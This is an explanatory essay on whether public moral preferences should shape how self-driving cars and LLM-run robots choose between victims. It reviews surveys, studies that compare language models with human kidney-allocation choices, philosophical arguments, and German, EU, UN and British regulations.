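Ng and Kasneci's *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (June 2026) applies the dilemmas to robots instead of cars. In each of its nine scenarios, a robot run by a language model must choose whom to help first. A companion robot can comfort a child or a grandparent through a distressing night, a rehabilitation robot can treat a chief executive or a homeless patient, and a hotel robot can evacuate three people or one. Whoever has to wait suffers, but nobody is certain to die.

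The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Using four prompt styles and 100 repetitions brought the total to 9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions.

The comparison with people used only the order of the countries on the Moral Machine's rescaled national scores. American visitors favoured the young more strongly than Chinese visitors did, for example, so the robot should help the younger person more often in English than in Chinese. The measure is

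τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Ties count only toward the total. A perfect match scores 1, and no relationship scores about 0. The overall score was 0.09. Mistral Large scored 0.32, and the other three models scored between −0.05 and 0.07.

A robot could score low without offending local opinion. In almost half of the tests on group size, a model gave identical answers for all four countries, in most cases because it always helped the larger group. Identical answers give a τ of 0, even though Moral Machine visitors in all four countries also usually spared the larger group.

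The differences between models are harder to justify. In the American status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini about 90%, so a homeless patient's place in the queue could depend on which software the clinic had bought. Answers also changed with the setting. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child in 14 of 16 tests of the companion robot, but leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 tests about a welfare appointment. That may be sensible, since the older person in the welfare scenario had chronic health needs and the younger one was an unemployed adult.

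Telling a model which country it was in made no difference to the average τ. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.32, but Ng and Kasneci had written those examples to agree with the national scores, so the improvement partly reflects models following the examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the examples lowered τ to −0.08.

The larger, younger or higher-status side was always listed first. Ng and Kasneci checked for a bias towards the first option by subtracting the same amount from every result. This check necessarily leaves the order of the countries almost unchanged, and it cannot rule out a bias that is stronger in one language than in another.

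A bigger problem is that the human data cover only cars and date from 2016 and 2017. Nobody asked people in Japan or Mexico, for example, whom a care robot should comfort first. The audit is good evidence that these models apply inconsistent priorities, but it provides no evidence on whether people in different countries disagree about robots.

### Who gets the kidney?

Human data do exist for transplants, where the dilemma is real because one kidney cannot go to two patients. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine language models with participants in earlier studies. In one of those studies, 289 people judged every pairing of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

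People gave age the most weight. They ranked a young heavy drinker above an old light drinker in the same state of health, but they could prefer the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. This resembles the Moral Machine, where age mattered more than jaywalking. The comparison is only approximate, because heavy drinking may suggest a worse medical outcome as well as blame.

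*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used human data from a study that separated blame from medical effects. People chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed only in that one had a history of drinking, drug use or smoking, and the medical effects were equal. About 68% of people chose the patient without the habit, 3% chose the other, and about 29% wanted a random choice. Blame therefore matters to many people even when it doesn't predict how the treatment will turn out.

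Professional guidance on age varies more than lay opinion. Dickerson and colleagues list four main principles in the literature on scarce treatment: maximising benefit, treating people equally, favouring those who are useful to others, and giving priority to the worst off. The first and last can favour young patients, who usually have more years to gain and may count as worse off because they have lived fewer. Treating people equally supports choosing patients by lottery instead.

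Actual rules reflect this split. The American system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors uses four inputs, including age but not drinking or family dependants, to estimate how long an adult will live after a transplant. Candidates with the best estimates get priority for the kidneys likely to last longest. In March 2020, the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care warned that hospitals might need an age limit for admission to intensive care, while German medical societies ruled out calendar age as a criterion and told doctors to consider the chance of successful treatment.

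The German doctors' position is close to Rule 9 for cars, while the American kidney score is closer to what lay people chose. The disagreement over age therefore extends beyond cars, but it doesn't simply divide the public from professionals. The American score counts the years a patient may have left, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to weigh in the hijacked aircraft case.

An algorithm can also disadvantage older patients without using their age. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, mention several ways to allocate critical-care beds, including first come, first served, points for the severity of illness, and a predicted probability of death. If older patients die more often, a rule that favours likely survivors will rank them lower on average. Johnston and colleagues surveyed 193 people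 about whole policies, described by their results for efficiency and fairness, instead of about two patients. That seems a better way to consult the public on a rule that will apply to thousands of people.

### Models as medical advisers

The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested, from 2024 and early 2025, agreed with most people when transplant candidates differed only in age or only in drinking, but diverged from them when candidates differed in both. Many models favored the lighter drinker over the younger patient, while two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. The models also rarely flipped a coin when they had the option, although people did so fairly often.

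Hosseini and colleagues reversed the roles in their 2026 study, testing 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, some both with and without extended reasoning. The models rated patients as responsible for their habits as people did, at 4.4 out of 5, but most then left the choice of who got the kidney to chance. Reasoning models gave it to the patient without the habit only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

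Hosseini and colleagues think the difference from the earlier study comes from the scenario, in which the patients differ only in a bad habit. The difference does not show that newer models have become more impartial in general. No one appears to have published a test of the 2026 models on age.

### What carries over from cars

Lay people's preference for the young also appears in kidney allocation, as does the lesser weight they give to blame. Other findings depend on features specific to cars. Kidney patients are not divided into passengers and pedestrians, and nobody can protect himself by buying an allocation program that favours him. The evidence on national differences is the weakest, because participants in the kidney studies were mostly from Western countries and the robot audit reused human data on crashes.

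Developers could train a model to follow whichever public they chose. Dickerson and colleagues trained one language model on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, which raised its accuracy in predicting those people's other choices from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree, which a regulator could read, reached 78%. If the aim is only to reproduce people's choices, a language model seems a needlessly opaque way to do it.

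Closely matching people's average answers would not make a model's choices right. A model that reproduced the Moral Machine averages perfectly would favour executives over homeless people, a bias that many visitors dropped when they could set a policy directly. An average also doesn't show that people in a country agree with each other. Two-thirds of people in the kidney study gave the organ to the patient without the bad habit, but when asked whether it was unfair to decide on that basis, their average answer was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

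## Should public preferences shape the rules?

A government that knew exactly what its citizens wanted self-driving cars to do in a crash could use that knowledge in three ways. It could make the majority's preference the rule. It could decide which rules are morally and legally acceptable, and let the public choose among those. Or it could set the rule without the public and use surveys only to find out what it will have to explain. A good argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others, and some of the disagreement over the Moral Machine comes from failing to distinguish them.

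### Will people refuse cars whose rules they dislike?

The Moral Machine team's main argument is practical. According to a summary by Scimex, a science news service, for people to embrace self-driving cars, somebody has to find out which ethical rules the public will accept. Delaying the switch to safer cars could lead to more deaths than the best crash rule would prevent.

This argument works whether or not the public is right, which is also its weakness. If enough customers refused to ride in cars that gave an ethnic minority equal protection, then by the same reasoning cars should protect that minority less. Hardly anyone would accept such a racist rule, so something other than sales has to limit the rules a government will consider.

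The argument also doesn't support the conclusion the Moral Machine team wanted. The Americans surveyed in 2015 approved of harm-minimising cars but were reluctant to buy one. A regulator who cared only about uptake would therefore protect passengers, whom Moral Machine visitors slightly disfavoured. In the Korean choice experiment, the crash rule had no significant effect on a car's appeal. On this evidence, a government should check that a proposed rule won't deter people from buying the cars, but it has little practical reason to copy the public's survey answers.

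### A say for the people at risk

The democratic argument is that people who have to live with a risk, including pedestrians who never buy a car, should have a say in how the government distributes it. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that while officials are choosing between policies, public support for one counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. A policy can still be legitimate if most people dislike it, as long as they had some part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators.

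That argument supports public participation in the decision, but answering a survey is a limited form of participation. Visitors to the Moral Machine heard no arguments from anyone who disagreed, and few of them were old enough to lose much from a rule that spares the young. Letting every owner program her own car would be worse, because people outside the car would have no say. Savulescu and colleagues expect owners to protect people like themselves or their own families.

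Majorities can also vote in their own interest. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. They would generally give weight to majority opinion, but not when it is directed against an identifiable minority. The preference for saving children is less open to this objection than most preferences about personal features, since hardly any of the people who hold it are children. But parents have an interest in it, and it would still disadvantage elderly people.

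### From a survey result to an "ought"

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes deriving a moral conclusion from facts alone as the naturalistic fallacy, and illustrates it with an argument like "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical." The argument "Most people would spare the child, so the car should spare the child" commits the same fallacy. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's actual preferences would make it valid, but that premise is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

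Leaving race out of the Moral Machine does not remove the problem of prejudice in public preferences. If a culture values the members of some minority less, an accurate record of its preferences would include that, so the omission was itself an ethical choice. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. *Machine Ethics* (2023) uses the analogy of a school curriculum, arguing that parents would be furious if a government told teachers that children must imitate the majority.

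A weaker premise fills the gap without excusing slavery, namely that where several rules are morally acceptable, a government ought to choose the one its citizens prefer. Together with a survey result, this premise yields an "ought". The logical objection therefore rules out deriving a crash rule from a poll alone, but not letting the public choose among acceptable rules.

Savulescu and colleagues give public opinion a larger role. They treat widely shared moral intuitions as evidence of what is right, unless those intuitions turn out to come from prejudice. They also think an intuition has more support when people from different cultures share it. Such agreement calls for some caution because, as they acknowledge, the belief that women are inferior was once almost universal.

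### John Harris against the "Moral Machinists"

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attributes a four-step argument to the researchers and rejects every step. In his account, they first find out what the public would prefer to happen. Second, they claim popular acceptance for it and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement provides a moral licence. Fourth, they treat that licence as permission to program cars that kill people outside to save the people inside.

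Part of the complaint is about the quality of the answers. Harris argues that public morality develops slowly through history, art, literature and experience, and that quick answers to a kind of computer game are no substitute. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote his comparison of the project to "deciding whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer".

The rest of Harris's argument is about authority. In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors for murder after they had killed and eaten their cabin boy, although they had acted to save their own lives. In a case decided in 2000, doctors had to go through a long legal process before they could separate conjoined twins, which meant killing the weaker one. Harris argues that if a mature democracy takes this much care over a single death, it is naive to think that a survey can settle in advance whom a car may kill.

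Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that the law can change. A legislature may enact a popular preference unless the constitution forbids it, so a conflict with current law doesn't show that the preference is immoral. German law, unlike English law, can treat a killing like the sailors' as unlawful but excusable, because it would be too much to demand that people sacrifice themselves. Both of Harris's cases were also single emergencies, while a regulator writes a general rule for situations that will recur.

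This last reply supports Harris's case as much as it weakens it, because a regulator with years to think has less excuse than a drowning sailor for relying on snap judgements, including other people's.

But Harris is attacking a stronger claim than the researchers made. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not adopt the public's preferences. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report that Bonnefon later explained that the idea was never to decide by poll what ought to happen. Bonnefon criticised the German ethics commission for giving citizens no opportunity to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. Harris has a good case against turning majority preferences into law, but a much weaker one against governments finding out what their citizens think.

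### What a majority may not decide

Human rights law prevents majorities from deciding some questions. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) quotes the European Convention on Human Rights in connection with heart transplants. The Convention requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. It also requires that people enjoy their rights "without discrimination on any ground such as sex, race, colour" or other status. A government that let cars always hit the older person because most citizens preferred it would arguably deny old people the equal protection of the law. This objection would apply even if the whole population shared that preference, so better surveys would not answer it.

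Courts judge negligence by what a "reasonable person" would have done, but they don't let polls define that standard. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that evidence of how real people would have acted is irrelevant, because the standard is a legal one. A carmaker sued over a child's death might therefore gain little by citing a survey of public preferences.

It is less clear how much the Convention forbids. It names sex and race but not age, which would have to count as another "status". The law also accepts many distinctions by age, such as a minimum driving age, when there is a good reason for them. Savulescu describes a similar dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people in the UK believed that age limits for ventilators would be unlawful discrimination and others disagreed. Doctors used "frailty" instead, which Savulescu regards as a proxy for the chance, length and quality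 of survival. A carmaker could similarly use height or walking speed.

Equal rights also don't determine where a car should steer. In a true dilemma, somebody dies whatever the software does. Removing the program that picks victims wouldn't give everyone an equal chance of surviving, because a car that just keeps going kills whoever is in front of it. Human rights are much more useful for rejecting rules than for choosing among those that remain.

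### Can anyone trust judgements about particular crashes?

A different objection applies to philosophers as much as to the public. Königs (2022) argues in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* that judgements about particular trolley cases are unreliable, and that judgements about particular self-driving car crashes probably are too.

Philosophers have spent more than 40 years looking for a principle that explains why most people would pull the switch but would not push the man off the footbridge. Königs doubts there is one worth finding. In a version by the psychologist Joshua Greene, someone uses a switch to open a trapdoor, and the man falls onto the track. Most people find this acceptable, although he dies in the same way and for the same purpose as when someone pushes him. It's hard to see why using a switch instead of a hand should matter so much morally. Königs concludes that people's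 reactions to such cases depend on arbitrary features, and that crash dilemmas are similar enough to have the same problem.

He would start instead from general principles: killing fewer people is better than killing more, killing is worse than injuring, and people in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. He considers the Moral Machine's moral relevance doubtful because it collected judgements about cases.

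Königs doubts that people would judge realistic crashes better than simplified trolley cases. He argues that surveys about crashes simplify too, and that realism would mostly add risk and uncertainty, which people handle badly. He also considers whether general principles merely condense many judgements about cases, in which case bad judgements would have spoiled the principles. He answers that trolley and crash cases could only ever be a small part of those judgements.

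The argument is persuasive against treating one verdict on one crash as moral evidence. It is weaker against surveys in general, because a survey can ask about principles. The Moral Machine did this with sliders, and many visitors then dropped their bias towards executives, as one would expect if Königs is right about cases. But his approach doesn't resolve the hardest question, whether age should matter, since he lists age among the principles on which ethicists disagree.

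### Weighing opinion against theory

Savulescu and colleagues reject both obeying the public and ignoring it. Their alternative, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In Rawls's version, the judgements about cases are usually those of one careful thinker. Here they come from the public, and the aim is a policy instead of a complete moral theory. The procedure has three stages:

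1. Researchers collect preferences and screen them. They discard answers that change with the order or irrelevant wording of the questions, and make sure that the sample is representative and that people understood the issue and had time to think. Where they can, they compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive one do.
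2. They compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories and with professional guidelines.
3. Citizens' juries, where feasible, and then policymakers with expert help look for the policy that fits best.

The case for turning a public preference into policy is strong when several rival moral theories support it. Regulators should rule out any preference that conflicts with nearly all of those theories, however popular it is.

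Savulescu and colleagues apply this to three theories. Kantian ethics centers on the equal dignity of every person, and utilitarianism on achieving the greatest total well-being. In the simplified version of contractualism they use, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the crash.

| Should the car consider … | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
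|---|---|---|---|
| the number of lives? | No | Yes | Yes |
| sex? | No | No | No |
| age? | No | Yes | Plausibly, at least for large differences |

The contractualist argument for saving the larger group uses the same calculation as the German commission's comparison with vaccination. Someone equally likely to be any of the people in danger has a better chance of surviving if the car saves the larger group. The public also favours saving more people, and in a survey about intensive care, only two of 109 people wanted to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five.

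The screening in this example looks too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine results as robust, partly because the sample was so large, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to take part. They also hold that a preference should survive irrelevant changes of wording. Support for ignoring age changed a great deal depending on how the impartial answer was described, so the preference for the young might not have passed the first stage if they had applied that standard.

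Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready formula for weighing a popular preference that some ethical theories support and others reject. Four years later, Savulescu said that deciding whether theory or intuition should give way was still "work to be done".

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, propose human rights as a tie-breaker among moral theories. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of their book, they find the theories' verdict on age unclear, then use the right to equality to rule out considering it. Hölzer, a doctoral researcher who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, finds the proposal compelling but asks whether it adds an independent reason, since some of the theories already forbid discrimination. The proposal does seem to count equality twice. Human rights have legal force, which moral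 theories lack, and that is a reason to apply them at the start, before weighing the theories.

Hölzer also disputes one of the most important survey results. Paulo and Kirchmair rely on Bigman and Gray's second survey, which they read as showing that 81.6% of participants wanted to save more lives and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. Hölzer reads the supplementary data the other way round. The usual reading is more likely to be right, because 60% chose to save more lives in the first survey and support for equal treatment generally fell in the second. Still, it is awkward that specialists disagree about which option most participants chose.

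### May a car give priority to children?

A proposed rule might require a car that must hit either a child or an older person to spare the child, even if it has to swerve.

If the majority's preference sets the rule, the result depends on how the survey question is written. Nearly everyone saved the children when they had to choose, but only a minority did in two of the three surveys that let people decline. The government would also have to decide what "children" means, because a majority for "children over elderly people" doesn't settle a choice between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. In the intensive care study, people choosing between two infants generally saved the one with the longer life expectancy if the difference was large, but preferred a coin toss when the choice was between 40 and 41 years. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a rule for cars might likewise favour a 10-year-old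 over an 80-year-old but use a coin toss between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

If the public may only choose among permissible rules, somebody first has to establish whether this one is permissible. In Germany it isn't, because Rule 9 and the 2021 statute both exclude personal features, so the size of the majority doesn't matter. Elsewhere the theories have to be examined more closely, and their support for the young turns out to be conditional. Savulescu's contractualist example has a 20-year-old with about 60 years left and a 60-year-old with about 20. If you are equally likely to be either, your expected further years of life are

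The result is 0.5 × 60 = 30 if the rule saves the younger person, 0.5 × 20 = 10 if it saves the older person, and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 if it tosses a coin.

But your chance of surviving is 50% under all three rules, so contractualism favours the young only if people who don't know their own age would care about how long they live, not just whether they survive.

On Harris's own "fair innings" view, everyone below a threshold, originally about 70, has an equal claim to be saved, and people above it come second. A child would have priority over an 80-year-old but not over a 40-year-old. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because it frustrates more plans and hopes. Moral Machine visitors, by contrast, put the baby near the top of the characters to spare.

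Because reasonable views differ so much, a country whose law allows it could let its citizens choose between ignoring age, putting children ahead of the very old, and putting children ahead of everyone else. The choice is hypothetical for now because, as Hölzer points out, current systems can't reliably detect a person's age. Extra caution around children, which the European experts allow, is more practical, and how much slower everyone should drive near a school is a question the public can answer. Some correction may be necessary just to treat children equally, because smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect.

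Even if public opinion doesn't change the rule, surveys can show what a government needs to explain. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) argues that dilemma studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, though they are not a blueprint for cars. A government that forbids priority for children knows that many citizens will object and that almost none want the reverse. It can explain that cars slow down near children, that software that estimates ages would sometimes steer towards the child by mistake, and that the government does not value a life by the years remaining. A government that allowed priority for children would need to explain that choice to old people.

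An explanation is needed outside Europe too. Savulescu writes that East Asian societies have no public preference for saving younger lives, but the Moral Machine found one there, though it was weaker than elsewhere.

### Who decides when ethicists disagree?

The three theories give the same answer on sex, though for different reasons, so a policymaker can rely on it without knowing which theory is true. They disagree on age, so an official who defers to "the experts" there is really choosing one of the theories. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers may choose whichever theory suits their existing biases. They add that moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who may have unusual backgrounds and personalities. Excluding everyone else's intuitions, they argue, would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

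It is hard to see how ethicists could show that their judgements are more reliable than other people's. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss a system that learned moral principles from the intuitions of professional ethicists. To check that ethicists judge better than average, its designers would have needed an independent set of correct principles, and if they had those, they wouldn't have needed the ethicists. Experiments on order effects in trolley cases don't show that philosophers judge more reliably either.

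This undermines the authority of ethicists' verdicts much more than that of their arguments. If a philosopher shows that "equal treatment" could mean several different rules, or that the contractualist case for the young depends on counting years, anyone can check the reasoning. Ethicists therefore have a strong claim to be heard before a government draws up its list of permissible rules, and to object to any rule on it that no serious theory supports.

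They should not settle the rest by counting theories. Of the three theories in the table, two support taking age into account and one opposes it. Adding a strict egalitarian view, on which everyone gets an equal chance, would produce a tie. Savulescu accepts that a full exercise would include a wider range of theories, but whoever chose them would then have a good deal of control over the result.

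Some philosophers conclude from such lasting disagreement that crash rules need a political solution instead of a moral one. That seems right for rules about age. Voters can remove an elected legislature, and the legislature can revise the rule, even though it is no better placed than an ethics commission to know what is morally right. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair expect that rules may need to be revised, because people who accept a rule while most cars still have human drivers may think it wrong once hardly any do.

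## What have lawmakers actually written?

Germany and the European Union have banned self-driving cars from choosing between potential victims based on personal characteristics. Neither has decided whether a car should save the larger group. The newer United Nations rules and Great Britain's draft principles deal mainly with how manufacturers must show that their cars are safe. American law barely addresses crash dilemmas.

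### Germany's 2021 Act

Under Section 1e of the German act, every car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system. Kirchmair translates its three requirements, which in short are:

- The system must avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important they are and put human life first.
- If it can't avoid harming one human life or another, it may not weigh them by "personal characteristics".

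The first two requirements come almost directly from the ethics commission's Rule 2, which aims to reduce harm until none is left, and Rule 7, which puts people before animals and property. The third comes from Rule 9, but parliament left out that rule's ban on offsetting victims against one another. It also did not create a duty to save as many people as possible.

A government decree added a second ban in June 2022. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of other people's. When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, the decree bans it from treating the protection of those people as less important than protecting the occupants. Under this "Mercedes rule", a manufacturer could still treat both groups alike or follow the public's preference for pedestrians.

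Neither ban helps with the most familiar crash dilemma, in which an empty car is heading for five people and could swerve into one. The duty to avoid and reduce harm seems to favour swerving, but it leaves open whether a car may endanger someone who was safe. Kirchmair concludes that the decision falls to manufacturers and objects that private companies have no right to make it.

Manufacturers may have less freedom than the act's wording suggests. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another, and a court could interpret the act the same way. A company whose cars swerved into one person to save five might lose in court without having broken any explicit rule about the number of lives at stake.

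Kirchmair argues from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights that the law should address the number of victims. A state has to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable deadly accidents. If it forbids cars from saving the larger group, it lets people die whom the cars could have saved, but if it requires them to, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Making cars stay on course or choose at random would also lead to more deaths over many crashes than saving the larger group. Every option therefore affects somebody's right to life, and the state has to justify the one it picks.

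The closest precedent Kirchmair finds is a case about the Dubrovka Theatre in Moscow, where the authorities used gas against hostage-takers and exposed the hostages to it too. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, mainly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. But Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas a car that swerves into a bystander does not help her. On this reading, Article 2 neither forbids nor requires a rule to save the larger group. The argument supports criticizing parliament's silence more than it supports any particular rule.

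### The European Union's version

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains nearly the same two bans. It sets the requirements for type approval, the official certification that a vehicle design needs before sale. When a car faces an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also must not put protecting the people inside the car ahead of protecting people outside it.

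The next provision, which is harder to interpret, is that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. If an old pedestrian's fragility counts as vulnerability, the car should favour her over a young adult, but if it counts as a personal characteristic, the car must ignore it. The regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so the term probably means people without a vehicle around them, in which case the two provisions don't conflict.

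The regulation has no explicit rule about the number of victims. A car must "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users, and Kirchmair points out that this may or may not include steering towards a smaller group. The car should swerve if the phrase means minimising total expected deaths, but not if it means lowering risks without moving them onto somebody else.

So far the two bans apply to few vehicles. The regulation covers cars that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or while parking. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), manufacturers can use the EU's special scheme for these vehicles only if they register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. The 2026 amendment prepares the way for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, which move very slowly around car parks and are among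 the least likely to face a deadly dilemma. It leaves both bans unchanged.

The ban on personal characteristics will also be difficult to enforce. Officials assess a design before approving it, largely from the manufacturer's documents and tests. After a crash, they can use the data the car must record, such as when it began an emergency manoeuvre, whether it changed lanes in the previous 30 seconds and which software it was running. These data do not include how the car classified the people around it, so investigators could establish that it swerved, but perhaps not whether a pedestrian's age influenced the decision.

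Newer software makes this harder. In October 2026, Japan gave the UN's expert group a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model both perceives the road and decides what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one of Japan's concerns was how little of such a model's reasoning can be seen. The model might have learned to respond to height or walking speed even though no line of code mentions age. An official could check for this by running the same simulated crash with a child and then with an adult, much as researchers test language models for bias.

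### What the global rules require

The rules that governments adopted at the UN in June 2026 rely on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Regulators do not set a single score that every car must reach.

A safety case has three layers: claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car copes with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. It might argue that the car slows down wherever its view is blocked, so it can stop in time. The evidence would be thousands of simulated encounters, a smaller number on a test track and records from real streets. An official can reject the case if the simulation is unrealistic, or if the evidence covers only dry roads but the company wants to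 sell the car in Norway.

UN News lists further duties for manufacturers. Each manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and dealing with dangers from the first design until the last car is scrapped. It must also show that its test methods are credible, monitor how its cars perform after sale and report the results. Every car must store safety-relevant data. These duties account for software changes and for dangers that tests before sale will miss.

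The safety standard requires a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU's 2022 regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a human driver in a comparable situation. Because this definition is based on overall risk, a car can be free from unreasonable risk while making some people less safe. The numbers below are invented.

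| Deaths per billion kilometres | Human drivers | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The overall risk falls by 30%, so it is not unreasonable under the EU definition, but pedestrians are 25% more likely to die. The European expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should end up worse off. A regulator applying that recommendation would have to check the figures for each group separately.

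None of the published summaries of the global rules mentions crash dilemmas. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle-safety regulator, divides the draft into six subjects:

- general requirements for driving
- interactions between the car and its user
- the manufacturer's safety management
- testing
- the safety case
- monitoring after sale

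GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the guidance that UN experts submitted in November covers much the same topics. A summary could leave out a clause on whom a car should hit, because such a clause can be short. The EU's two bans take up only two sentences of a 64-page regulation. But the question is clearly not one of the main subjects of the global rules.

The standard of a competent and careful driver doesn't provide an answer either. Such a driver would prevent many dilemmas by slowing down earlier. But if she still had to hit one person or five, being competent and careful would not determine her choice, and the surveys suggest that careful people would disagree.

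Manufacturers will also have some freedom to decide how to define this driver. Under wording proposed for the GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry on the subject, manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea and allow for national differences, and officials should not presume that any one approach is better. A careful driver in Tokyo may leave a larger or smaller gap than a careful driver in Rome, but this difference in driving habits has little to do with whether Japanese and Italian respondents would spare the same people.

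### One set of rules, two agreements

Governments adopted the same requirements twice on 24 June, because countries make vehicle rules together under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement. Some countries belong to both agreements, but those three belong only to the later one.

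The main difference is whether countries accept one another's approvals. Under the 1958 agreement, a car that one participating country has approved can go on sale in the others without further checks. That suits Europe, where officials approve a vehicle's design before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can investigate and order recalls later, so there is no American approval for other countries to recognise. A country can still belong to the agreement without issuing type approvals, as Australia does. China approves vehicles before sale, but under its own national standards, and joining would require it to accept approvals issued abroad.

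The 1998 agreement lets countries write common rules without this commitment. After a vote, each country is expected to start putting all or part of the rules into national law. According to NHTSA's notice, a country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. American support for the global rules therefore did not change American law.

The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, had not taken effect by early December 2026 either. UN News and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 would have to object, which seems very unlikely after a unanimous vote. A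 party can also stay in the agreement without applying the regulation.

### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar imaginary driver. The transport secretary may authorise a self-driving car only if it can travel safely and legally without a human in control, and must pay particular attention to a statement of safety principles when judging this. Under the act, the statement must aim to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with the cars than without them.

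The standard emerged from a long argument. The Law Commissions, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed three possible standards during a four-year review:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

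On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out for consultation. Self-driving cars should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
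8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate

Principle 6 comes closest to a crash rule. A car should try to minimise the risk to its occupants and other road users, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When a danger arises, it should minimise the potential for harm. The car in the invented example, which saved passengers but killed more pedestrians, might fail the test of disproportionate risk even though its overall record was better. How badly it failed would depend on what "disproportionate" means.

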